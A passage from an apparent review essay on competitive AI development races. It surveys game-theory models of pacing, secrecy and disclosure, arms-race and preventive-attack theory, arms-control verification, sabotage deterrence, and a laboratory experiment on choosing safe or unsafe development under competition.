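Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's new models stay internal for a fixed time L. The models earn profits, create danger and become visible to the rival only after deployment. Both firms start out pacing, and each will race permanently if it discovers that the other has started racing. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether a firm should race in secret under these conditions.

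This example uses the earlier values, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, with a constant hazard of 0.9. It counts all payoffs from the date when the first secretly built models come out, because nothing the firm does can affect its profits before then.

1. If the firm keeps pacing, it expects 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4.
2. If it has raced in secret, its deployed models now improve at full speed. Its rival discovers this and starts racing as well, but the rival's faster models take another L to reach the market. During this time, the firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Discounting and the hazard reduce their value at a rate of 3.9, so the net rate of decline is 2.4. This period is worth (1 − exp(−2.4L))/2.4.
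3. Afterwards, both firms' deployed models improve at full speed. Profits grow at a rate of only 1 and the net rate of decline is 2.9. This period is worth exp(−2.4L)/2.9.
4. The total is about 0.417 − 0.072 × exp(−2.4L). It equals 0.4 when exp(−2.4L) is about 0.232, which gives an L of about 0.61.

Pacing therefore lasts only if models stay hidden for less than about 0.61 time units. With a longer delay, a firm can secretly build a large enough lead to make it worth provoking a race. At the 0.61 limit, that lead is about 0.30, and the rival can never close it because both firms race at the same speed.

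The limit depends strongly on the hazard. The table keeps the other values the same.

| Hazard | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Secrecy does the most harm when the hazard is moderate. If the hazard is too low, firms race even when they can see each other, and if it is high enough, each would pace even without seeing the other. At a hazard of 0.9, faster safety work would have the same effect as openness, because raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower the upper cutoff to 0.8 and the firms would keep pacing however long the delay.

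The limit of 0.61 is in the model's time units, not months. If the discount rate of 3 stood for 30 percent a year, one time unit would be ten years, so the limit would be about six years and the hazard 9 percent a year. Firms that expected their profits and dangers to grow much faster would have a much shorter limit.

Fudenberg and Koh infer that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to a third-party evaluator working inside the company. This would shorten the delay before rivals discover that progress, without requiring earlier releases. But however long the delay, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms race, so openness makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

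The model probably understates one danger of secrecy because it assumes that hidden AI systems are harmless until a firm deploys them. If a firm's internal systems could cause a disaster, one might happen before anyone outside the firm knew that a race was under way. The fixed delay is also a simplification, since an AI company can choose how long to hold back a system, and a company that wanted to pull far ahead of its rivals would have a reason to wait. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), a firm that has made a breakthrough has a similar choice between announcing it, which earns an immediate reward if the firm is first, and keeping it secret.

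### When seeing progress makes firms hurry

In an earlier economic model, secrecy about progress slows a race. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, study two firms that keep improving an invention until one files a patent, which ends the race and gives that firm more than its rival. Improvements arrive at random, and neither firm can see the other's.

Suppose a firm has an invention worth 60 that another year's work would make worth 80, and the firm gets nothing if its rival files a patent first. It should wait if the rival's chance of filing within the year is below 25 percent. Early in the race, the rival probably has little to patent, so the risk is small. As time passes, the rival is more likely to be close to filing, and each firm becomes willing to patent a less valuable invention.

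If progress is public, the firms don't have this early period of calm. A firm that sees its rival has a good invention expects the rival to file soon, so it wants to file first. The rival reasons the same way, and both become willing to file much earlier. Hopenhayn and Squintani prove that, under certain conditions on the payoffs, the race is shorter on average when progress is public. Firms that can see each other's progress are about as quick to file from the start as firms with private information become after a very long race.

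*Potential competition in preemption games*, by Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012), has a similar result for firms that don't know whether a rival has entered the race. Firms tend to lose less profit by rushing when information is private.

If filing a patent represents releasing an AI system, and an early release means less testing, these results agree with Armstrong and colleagues that seeing a rival's capability can raise the risk. They are also compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where monitoring helps because a firm can respond to a rival's restraint with restraint of its own. A firm in a patent race can respond to its rival's progress only by finishing sooner.

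Secrecy can also hide that a rival has dropped out. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) describes a company that doesn't notice its competitor's silent exit and goes on to "win" a project that was bound to fail. Similarly, if an AI developer paused without telling anyone, its rival could keep racing without knowing that the competition had stopped.

### Does news of progress encourage or discourage rivals?

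In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2019) examine a two-stage contest in which the first stage may turn out to be impossible. When one competitor completes it, the news encourages the other by proving that the stage is possible, but also discourages the other by showing that it is behind.

Whether the laggard continues depends on the size of the prize. Suppose that effort costs 1 a year, the first stage takes one year on average, the second takes two, and the discount rate is 10 percent. The leader will finish if the prize is at least 2, but the laggard will continue only if it is at least 4.2. If the prize is between these amounts, the laggard drops out on learning of the breakthrough.

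If competitors know that the organiser would announce a success, they also learn from the absence of an announcement. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the first stage is possible, and that if it is, each of them would take a year on average to complete it. After a year without success, a competitor that can see only its own results puts the chance at about 27 percent, provided the second stage takes so long that nobody would have finished it yet. If it also knows that its rival has not succeeded either, it puts the chance at 12 percent. Competitors who share all their results therefore give up sooner.

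Bimpikis and colleagues find that when the prize is large enough to keep laggards in, a contest is more likely to reach its goal if partial progress is kept secret than if it is announced immediately, for the same expected spending on prizes. But contests with immediate announcements finish sooner when they succeed. Under some conditions, the best of the policies they compare is to say nothing for a set period and then announce any progress. Khorasani, Körpeoğlu and Krishnan (2024), in *Dynamic Development Contests*, find a different policy for an organiser with too little prize money. Each time there is a change in who is ahead, the organiser reveals it immediately with some probability, which never falls as the contest goes on.

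These organisers want as much effort as possible. A government worried about an AI race would often want less, so it would have to draw the opposite policy lessons from the results. News that a leader is far ahead could calm the race if the laggard then gave up. But the prize for transformative AI may be so large that few laggards would give up, in which case announcing a breakthrough could mainly show everyone else that the approach works. Neither contest model includes a disaster, so neither can show whether a discouraged laggard would quit or, as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, gamble on an unsafe system.

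### More rivals, disputed dangers and the pace of safety work

The argument in *Racing to Ruin* holds for any number of firms if they observe each other perfectly and trust each other completely. If they doubt each other's rationality, adding rivals should make restraint harder, because the danger persists if even one firm never stops. A developer that gives each of four rivals an independent 80 percent chance of being rational should put the chance that all four are rational at about 41 percent. Fudenberg and Koh also suggest that if a second firm near the frontier adds to the danger, stopping first could embolden the others by lowering the hazard they face.

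Both papers assume that the firms know the hazard and agree about it. In the example with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, a firm that thought the hazard was 0.4 would race even if its rival thought it was 0.9 and offered to pace. Better monitoring wouldn't settle this disagreement. The more worried firm would see the other racing and might take it for a crazy type, even though evidence about the danger could have changed the other firm's mind.

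The safety threshold raises a similar problem. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* always know whether the frontier is above it, but nobody can yet tell this for real AI systems. Two developers could both intend to pace and still disagree about how fast that allowed them to go.

In the model, the firms also cannot control g, the speed of safety work. In reality, developers do much of this work themselves, and a firm that slowed capability research could move staff and computing power to safety. If that raised g, a slowdown would be worth more than the model implies. But one threshold protects both firms, so each might leave the work to the other. Safety research may also need access to the most capable models, so pausing their development could lower g.

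Finally, *Racing to Ruin* treats stopping as permanent, while an AI developer can resume training whenever it likes. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms can resume, τR is no longer an upper limit. Firms could use the threat of resuming to hold each other to an earlier stop, but the same kind of threat could also sustain a race that goes further.

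## Arms-race theory: secrecy, misjudged strength and preventive attack

A state that falls behind in an AI race can hurry, gamble or give up, as a company can, but it can also attack the leader. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the US research organisation RAND, Karl Mueller lists possible means of attack, including missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination. A race between states can therefore end in war as well as in an AI disaster, and the war can come before anyone has built the technology. A state that expects a rival to become far stronger may strike while it still can. Its decision depends on what it believes about the rival's intentions and progress.

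### How a small doubt about intentions spreads

When one state arms to protect itself, it can make another feel less safe, even if neither wants a war. Robert Jervis analysed this problem, the security dilemma, in 1978. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, explain that Jervis modelled it as a stag hunt, a game in which each state's best outcome is for neither to arm, but each would rather arm than be the only one without weapons. If both states know they share these preferences, they should be able to stay unarmed, so Jervis blamed arms races partly on leaders' failure to understand the dilemma.

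Andrew Kydd's 1997 model added uncertainty about states' motives. In it, some states are greedy and want war, while others want only security. With these two types, security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. Baliga and Sjöström show that when states differ by degree, even a very small chance of facing an aggressive rival can make everyone arm.

Suppose that a state loses 10 if only its rival arms, and gains an edge worth 0.4 if it arms alone. Each state also has its own cost of arming, which may be political or moral as well as financial. The cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8, and only the state itself knows it. If a state thinks its rival will arm with probability p, it does better to arm when its own cost is below 0.4(1 − p) + 10p. Fear then spreads as follows:

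1. A state with a cost below 0.4 arms whatever its rival does. Only 5 percent of states are like this.
2. A state that expects those 5 percent to arm will arm too if its own cost is below 0.88. That raises the share to 11 percent.
3. Against an 11 percent chance, states with costs up to about 1.46 arm, which raises the share to 18 percent.
4. The same reasoning takes the share to 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100 percent.

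In the only equilibrium, both states arm, although in 90 percent of pairs neither state would have armed against a rival it knew to be peaceful. Both would still arm if only one state in a thousand were aggressive.

The chain continues only if each step adds more states. If the other 95 percent of states all had costs above 4, the second step would add none and the share would stay at 5 percent. This may partly explain why firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model of trust, where a rival is either rational or certain to race, can stop racing despite serious doubts about each other. If real developers differ by degree in how much they want to win, small doubts could do more harm than in that model.

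The chain also requires each state to be unsure of the other's cost. If everyone knew one state's cost, there would be an equilibrium in which that state stayed unarmed whenever its cost was at least 0.88, which is 89 percent of the time. In those cases, its rival would arm only if the rival was one of the aggressive 5 percent. One side can therefore prevent most of the arming by making its own motives clear.

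Talks can help even if nobody can enforce a promise. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each state announces that it is a hawk or a dove before deciding whether to arm. In one equilibrium, states with intermediate arming costs say they are hawks, while the most peaceful and the most aggressive states both say they are doves. If both states say they are hawks, neither arms. If one says hawk and the other says dove, both arm. If both say they are doves, only the aggressive ones arm.

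The intermediate states accept more arms races in return for knowing what their rival will do. They no longer pass as doves, which interrupts the chain of fear among the doves. Solving the equations for the example above shows that the chance that anyone arms falls from 100 to about 56 percent. If only one state in a thousand is aggressive, it falls to about 14 percent.

But talking works only because most states would rather stay unarmed if their rival does. If each state gains so much from arming alone that it would arm even against an unarmed rival, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and talking does not change the outcome.

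### When a coming shift in power leads to attack

A state on the way to dominance can promise not to abuse it, but nobody may be able to enforce that promise later. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) therefore includes preventive war among the risks of an AGI race. Governments that believe AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else have a reason to fight to stop a rival from getting it, and this belief could cause a war even if it were false.

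Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *Known Unknowns*, find that the risk of preventive attack depends on whether the threatened state can see the investment behind a shift in power. If it can, the threat of attack deters the investment and the states stay at peace. If the investment is hard to see, the rising state may try to complete the shift before the threatened state can stop it, and the threatened state may attack without conclusive evidence.

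For example, suppose a weapons programme would be worth 5 to the rising state and cost it 3. The threatened state loses 10 if the programme succeeds and 2 if it attacks. An attack always stops the programme, and it does the rising state the same harm whether or not it was building anything. If programmes are visible, the threatened state would attack any it saw, so the rising state never starts one.

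If the programme is hidden, the threatened state prefers to attack when it thinks the chance of a programme is above 20 percent. A rising state that never built would face no attack, so it would gain by building. If it always built, it would always be attacked and waste its money, so in equilibrium it builds 20 percent of the time and the threatened state attacks 40 percent of the time. Four in five attacks hit a state with no programme. If an attack cost only 1, the rising state would build half as often, but nine in ten attacks would be mistakes.

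The threatened state also has to estimate how soon the rival will finish. Suppose it values next year's gains and losses 10 percent less than this year's, and there is a 20 percent chance that the programme collapses within the year. Waiting a year is then better than attacking now if the rival has less than about an 8 percent chance of finishing in that time. New intelligence could push the state's estimate of that chance above 8 percent and start a war, even if the programme itself had not changed. Experts disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, so such estimates could be badly wrong in either direction for AI.

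### Why states hide their strength

A weak state with nothing to hide may still refuse inspectors because it relies on its rivals' uncertainty for protection. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, cite Saddam Hussein, who had no weapons of mass destruction in the late 1990s but refused to remove all doubt because he thought his enemies would attack if they knew he had none.

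Their model has a big power that may attack and a small power that may acquire advanced weapons. In a simplified version, the big power's leader is a dove who never attacks (50 percent probability), a hawk who always does (10 percent), or an opportunist (40 percent). An opportunist gains 1 by attacking the small power if it is unarmed and loses 3 if it is armed. The small power loses 10 in an attack if it is unarmed and 6 if it is armed. Acquiring the weapons also reduces its payoff by 1.

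| | Small power arms | Big power attacks | Small power's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors reveal everything | 100% | 10% | −1.6 |
| Nobody reveals anything | 25% | 25% | −2.5 |

With inspections, the small power would face attack by opportunists as well as hawks if it were unarmed, so it arms. Without inspections, opportunists attack only some of the time, because the small power might be armed. This "deterrence by doubt" protects the small power well enough that it usually doesn't arm. The big power then faces fewer armed rivals, but opportunists sometimes attack a small power that turns out to be armed. In this example, the small power would be better off with inspections, though in other examples both sides gain from ambiguity.

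In the full model, an armed state may hesitate to reveal its weapons, even though doing so could deter opportunists, because the big power could take it as a sign that the state is the kind that would share weapons with terrorists. If such a state is dangerous enough, revealing the weapons invites an attack.

States may also create uncertainty through their own military spending. Suppose a rival can't see a state's arms and offers it better terms if it believes the state is strong. If the rival were sure the state had armed heavily, the state could secretly save the money and still get the better terms. If the rival were sure it hadn't, the state could gain by arming in secret. Neither belief can last, so the rival has to guess, and a wrong guess can lead to war. Revealing a new capability would remove some of this doubt, but might also teach the rival how to counter it.

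In the accident-risk models, a leader that learns its rival is far behind can usually slow down. In arms-race theory, the same news could encourage the leader to attack or threaten the rival. A state that is behind in AI might therefore refuse to publish its test results, even if publishing them would make the race safer.

### What inspectors would have to see

Arms-control inspectors must see enough to catch a violation, but what they see may also show a rival where to attack. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) examines this tension. If inspectors had to see 60 percent of a state's facilities to verify a deal, but the state would feel exposed once they had seen 40 percent, the two sides would not reach a deal even if both wanted fewer weapons.

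In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look alike, and the same models may run throughout the economy and the armed forces. To check how a state uses them, inspectors might need its algorithms, its training data and details of its military systems. Inspecting a nuclear power plant, by contrast, reveals little about a country's conventional forces.

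Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that would make military AI easier to recognise, for example by requiring separate hardware or digital watermarks. They point out that American and Soviet planners made missiles and space rockets easier to tell apart by putting missiles in remote underground silos and keeping space launchers above ground. Such rules could help states count each other's AI-enabled weapons, but they would help much less if a state feared the general-purpose model itself, which a company could train openly as a civilian product. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that the major powers will reach AI milestones at about the same time, so their proposal barely covers a race in which one side has a large lead.

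Miles Brundage, in the same collection, is more hopeful because advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies make. Inspectors could check how a country uses most of its chips and try to limit the unexplained remainder, or "dark compute". If training a dangerous model takes 20 percent of a country's chips and inspectors can account for 95 percent, the country can't train one in secret. Inspectors could confirm a slowdown this way without revealing how good the country's models are. But better algorithms reduce the computing power a model needs, so a remainder that is safe today might not be safe in two years. Brundage also notes that a country can control chips in data centres abroad, which makes them harder to count.

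### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter any rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project. For this to work, the states making the threat have to notice the bid in time, be able to stop it and be willing to try.

Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 10 to the leader and a sabotaged one is worth −4. The bid is worthwhile if the chance of sabotage is below about 71 percent. If rivals notice 80 percent of bids and can stop 80 percent of those they notice, the chance is 64 percent and the leader goes ahead. If they notice 95 percent, it rises to 76 percent and the leader holds back. Secrecy therefore weakens this kind of deterrence. Debs and Monteiro's result suggests that it could also lead rivals to sabotage a project that was not a bid for dominance.

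Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, discusses leaving AI facilities open to attack as one way for a leader to reassure its rivals. He notes that this would be hard for the United States because its AI industry is large and has spare capacity, and private companies own much of it. It would also conflict with another of his strategies, protecting AI facilities so well that an attack would probably fail.

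Another risk is that states would carry out sabotage instead of only threatening it. Mueller points out that even a small chance of success can make an attack tempting when it requires few resources, as a covert cyberattack may. Threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker that expects to remain anonymous. He therefore considers the ability to identify attackers especially valuable, because it strengthens deterrence without making a rival feel less secure.

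A laggard might not want to attack. Mueller suggests that China could let US companies do the pioneering work, copy it and then put it to better use, in which case attacking those companies would harm its own plans. Brundage cites RAND research that found leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state hackers. Until then, a laggard may be able to steal a leader's technology instead of having to destroy it. Better security would protect the leader's advantage, but it would also remove this alternative to an attack.

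### Would AI overturn nuclear deterrence?

The case for preventive attack assumes that losing the race would be disastrous. In the RAND collection, James Fearon doubts that it would be for states with nuclear weapons. To escape retaliation, an AI-enabled attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's weapons at once or build an almost perfect defence, and it couldn't test either plan under real conditions.

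An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 nuclear weapons has only about a 13 percent chance of destroying them all, if each attempt is independent. The defender can also add decoys, move its weapons or find new ways to deliver them. Fearon concludes that getting AGI first would not let a state conquer or freely coerce a nuclear-armed rival, and that fear of losing the race therefore does not justify an attack or a costly arms race.

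Fearon's argument is much weaker for states without nuclear weapons, and for disputes over territory that neither nuclear power considers vital. He accepts that AI could make existing nuclear forces less secure for a time, and that the steps states take to restore deterrence could themselves be dangerous. He considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

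Mueller adds that a government might attack a rival if it wrongly believes the rival's AI will soon make its own nuclear weapons useless. He therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military power of AGI. He concedes that governments have little control over such claims, because AI companies make them to attract investment.

### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps argues in the collection that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states know little about each other's capabilities and intentions. A quick and fairly open race would shorten that period. She also expects AGI to help governments foresee how a crisis might escalate, although Fearon and Mueller both doubt that it could reliably predict wars.

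Brundage replies to this kind of argument with a concern from the accident-risk models, that speed makes developers cut safety. A faster race can lower the risk of war while raising the risk of an accident. If the chance of war is 2 percent a year, shortening a ten-year race to five years lowers the total chance of war from about 18 percent to 10 percent. But if the faster race also raises the risk of an AI disaster from 5 to 20 percent, the world is worse off. Kreps's case also depends on rivals sharing information while they hurry, and she acknowledges that a state may be at a disadvantage if it is open while its rival keeps secrets. A race that is both fast and secret would have the dangers she describes and the ones Brundage describes.

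### How quickly must a country notice?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two equal countries that each choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline speed or accelerate by giving less attention to risk. The first to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the expected harm from accidents, misuse and war. A cautious country beats an accelerating one with probability x, which is below 0.5.

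A country that accelerates while its rival is cautious gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. With A at 10, B at 4 and x at 0.3, the gain is 1.2. As in the earlier example of two developers, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma when the danger is low (c = 1) and a coordination problem when it is high (c = 2).

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, any of which may bring AGI. If one country accelerates, its rival can then punish it by accelerating permanently. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if both speeds bring in the same profits before AGI arrives, two cautious countries each expect a payoff of 7, while a country that accelerates without its rival ever noticing expects 7.2. Once both are accelerating, each expects only 6.

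Whether the threat of punishment works depends on the detection delay. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, both countries can stay cautious as long as each would notice the other's acceleration within 17 rounds. If the chance is 30 percent, they have only five rounds. Monitoring that is fast enough when AGI seems distant may therefore become too slow as it gets closer. Fudenberg and Koh's models also depend on rivals noticing a change of course quickly, but in those models shortening the delay can sometimes make outcomes worse before further shortening improves them.

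The RAND model assumes that the countries are equally placed and agree about the size of c. It can't show how a lead changes the choice, or what happens if one government thinks the danger is real and the other doesn't.

### When a safer lead invites attack

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a larger known lead takes more precautions. This also benefits the laggard, which would rather lose to a safe AI than suffer a disaster. If nothing else changed, a larger lead would therefore give the laggard less reason to attack. But a larger lead may also make losing worse, because a rival that is far ahead could use its AI to dominate the others. In the model, this would mean that enmity rises with the lead.

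The table uses that model's rule for the leader's safety level, s = Δ/e, capped at 1. Suppose the laggard can sabotage the leader's project and values the result of doing so, including any retaliation, at 0.3. It attacks if it expects letting the leader win to be worth less than 0.3.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Disaster risk without an attack | Laggard's payoff without an attack | Does it attack? |
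|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.2 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | Yes |

The laggard attacks at the smallest lead because the leader is likely to cause a disaster. When the lead is largest and enmity is high, it attacks even though the leader is taking every precaution. It fears what the leader will do with a working AI, so more safety work by the leader would not prevent the attack.

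Fearon's argument implies that a nuclear-armed laggard belongs in the third row, since it could still protect its vital interests after losing. A laggard without nuclear weapons, or one that no longer trusts them, may be closer to the fourth. A leader could try to move such a laggard toward the third row by making defeat less harmful, for example by sharing the benefits of AI or accepting limits on its military use. In the example, lowering e from 0.9 to 0.7 is just enough to remove the laggard's reason to attack, if it trusts the leader to keep its word.

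The same conditions determine whether a leader should publicise its lead. Evidence of a large lead might persuade a laggard to stop racing if it expects fair treatment, but a laggard that expects domination could conclude that it has little time left to act.

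## Experiments and simulation exercises

The theoretical models disagree about who takes risks in a race, and nearly all assume that developers work out their best choice. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han examined how people actually choose. They recruited 471 people online, matched them in pairs and analysed the decisions of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

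### A race between safe and unsafe development

Each participant played a company. In every round, each company chose either Safe, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average length was nine rounds. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

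Choosing Unsafe also earned a company more points in each round. Against a rival that chose Safe, it earned 2.4 points instead of 1, and against one that chose Unsafe, 2 instead of 0.6. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a cap of 60 percent, a winner that chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

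The table shows what a company could expect to earn, in points, if each side made the same choice throughout.

| Cap on setback risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

With a cap of 10 percent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. With the higher caps, each company does best by matching its rival, and both do much better if both choose Safe than if both choose Unsafe.

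Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. They expected participants to choose Unsafe less often when the cap was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected attitudes to risk, which they measured with a choice between gambles, to affect how often people chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time under both caps, although two companies that always chose it would earn only a quarter as much under the 90 percent cap as under the 60 percent cap.

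Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent cap after seeing how participants in the first races behaved. Under this cap, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from each of the other groups is barely statistically significant. One of the paper's captions reverses the direction of the difference, apparently by mistake.

### Does falling behind make people less careful?

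The paper's main findings come from unplanned, exploratory analyses of what predicted an Unsafe choice. These analyses used 2,888 decisions from the second round onward.

The strongest predictor was the rival's last move. When a participant had just chosen Safe and the two companies were about level, an Unsafe move by the rival made the participant more likely to choose Unsafe in the next round. The coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002) would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent.

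The evidence about leads is weaker. After a round in which both companies chose Safe, each step of lead made an Unsafe choice less likely, with a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048). This would lower a 50 percent chance to 43 percent. But the result is significant only if the analysis controls for the participant's first-round choice. Without that control, the coefficient is −0.238 (p = 0.113).

The sign of a lead's effect also depends on what the participant did last. Adding the paper's coefficients gives the effect of one step of lead in each situation.

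| Participant's last move | Rival's last move | With first-round control | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.30 | −0.24 |
| Safe | Unsafe | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Unsafe | Safe | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.21 | +0.25 |

Participants who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when ahead. A simpler analysis that estimates one effect for all situations gives a slightly positive coefficient (0.065 with the control and 0.106 without), so leaders were no more careful on average. The title's claim that falling behind "drives" unsafe development is therefore much stronger than the results support.

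Nobody started the race ahead. Unsafe gains half a step more than Safe, so a company leads by half a step for each Unsafe move it has made beyond its rival's total. People who like choosing Unsafe therefore tend to get ahead, which can hide any effect a lead has in making them more cautious. The first-round control partly corrects for this, but a cleaner test would give randomly chosen participants a head start.

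The type of analysis that the researchers had registered also gives weaker results for the rival's behaviour. It allows each pair its own general tendency to choose Unsafe, and the estimated effects are 0.282 (p = 0.057) for the rival's last move and −0.286 (p = 0.064) for a lead. This analysis may understate how much people copy each other, because copying could be what caused some pairs' high level of Unsafe play. It is still reasonable to think that participants responded to their rivals, but the size of the response is uncertain.

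### What the experiment can say about AI developers

Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the behaviour of laggards to fear of falling behind, but the payment rules could also explain it, more simply. Only a winning or tied company could suffer a setback, so a participant who was sure to lose could earn more in every round by choosing Unsafe, at no risk.

The rules could reward losing on purpose. Suppose the cap is 90 percent and the rival always chooses Unsafe. If a company also chooses Unsafe every time, it ties and can expect about 7 points. If it instead chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on, it finishes half a step behind, wins no prize and keeps about 17 points.

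Each participant's haste also put only that participant at risk, whereas disaster is shared in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Participants therefore didn't have to consider whether either side's haste might ruin the other.

The experiment also did not test hidden capability, because participants could see both companies' choices, earnings, accumulated risk and position after each round. Their strong response to a rival's last move may depend on this visibility. If they had learned of an Unsafe move several rounds late, they might have kept choosing Safe for longer, or they might have assumed their rival was choosing Unsafe and done the same from the start.

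The participants were not AI developers either. They were 28 years old on average, 44 percent were South African, and they could earn up to £5 on top of a fixed £2. A company's board has more time to think and much more to lose, and it answers to investors and regulators. The experiment is better evidence that people in a visible race respond to each other than of how strongly an AI company would respond to its rivals.

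### The evolutionary model behind the task

The task is derived from the model in *To regulate or not*, which uses evolutionary game theory. Players in such a model occasionally compare their earnings with another player's and tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than working out the best strategy themselves. Successful strategies therefore spread through the population.

Two players race through W rounds for a prize, B. An unsafe player is s times as fast as a safe one, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses its earnings. Players may always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy their rival's last move. There are also smaller earnings in each round, but in a short race the prize matters far more:

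- Two safe players share the prize after W rounds, so each earns B/(2W) per round.
- Two unsafe players finish s times as fast, so each earns (1 − p)sB/(2W) per round on average.
- An unsafe player against a safe one wins the whole prize and earns (1 − p)sB/W per round, while the safe player gets almost nothing.

The players are better off if everyone is safe when (1 − p)s is below 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s.

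But safety spreads through copying only if it earns more against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. This requires

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If skipping precautions makes a player 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, players become safe without regulation. Between the two thresholds, they become unsafe, although all of them would earn more if everyone were safe. Below 33 percent, they earn more if everyone is unsafe, and the paper warns that regulation could do harm there. That warning depends on measuring welfare only by the competitors' earnings. If a setback also harmed the public, regulation could be worthwhile at a much lower p.

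In a long race, the prize is distant, so earnings in each round matter more. Safe strategies then spread more easily, sometimes even when the risk is low enough that players would earn more by being unsafe. Believing that transformative AI is close could therefore make developers less careful, even if each shortcut carried the same risk.

In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022) varied who competes with whom. The results hardly change if every player has the same number of rivals. But if a few players have many rivals and most have only a few, unsafe behaviour becomes much less common under almost all the conditions they simulated. They suggest that a regulator could influence the whole population by focusing on a few players. However, the players in this model are unequal in their connections, and a well-connected player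 has no head start.

Neither model can therefore show how being more capable affects a leader's behavior. It is also unclear how well a population of a hundred or more members copying one another represents a race between a few companies.

To explain the results of their experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han added a strategy to their model that begins with Unsafe and then copies the rival. When players in this version reliably copy the strategy of whoever earns more, Unsafe play almost disappears under the 90 percent cap, whereas real participants chose it more than half the time. The model can reproduce the broad pattern only if copying is much noisier. In the version that fits best, a player who meets someone earning 50 points more switches to that person's strategy only 62 percent of the time.

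### Leads in laboratory contests

Economists have run cleaner tests of how a lead affects effort, but their experiments don't include a risk of disaster. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) predicted that the leader in a patent race would work harder than the follower, and that both would work harder as the gap narrowed.

Zizzo (2002), also titled *Racing with uncertainty*, tested their theory in an experiment with a multi-stage patent race and found only limited support. Tied competitors did invest more near the end, but participants generally invested more as they progressed, so the tie may not have been the reason. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind. A widening gap also did not bring the race close to a monopoly, in which the leader would face no real competition. This suggests that a laggard won't necessarily give up when it is unlikely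 to win.

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) gave participants different starting positions, which avoids the problem of leads that come from the participants' own choices. Everyone knew where both sides stood, and average effort was highest among players who were tied. This agrees with the models in which a close race is the most intense. But more effort doesn't necessarily mean less care, because a developer that works harder when its rival is level could put the extra staff into testing as well as training.

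*Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) studied contests in which two people chose at the same time between a safe and a risky strategy, sometimes with one of them in the lead. In theory, the right choice depends on the size of the lead and on whether the two players' gambles tend to succeed or fail together. Participants mostly chose as the theory predicted.

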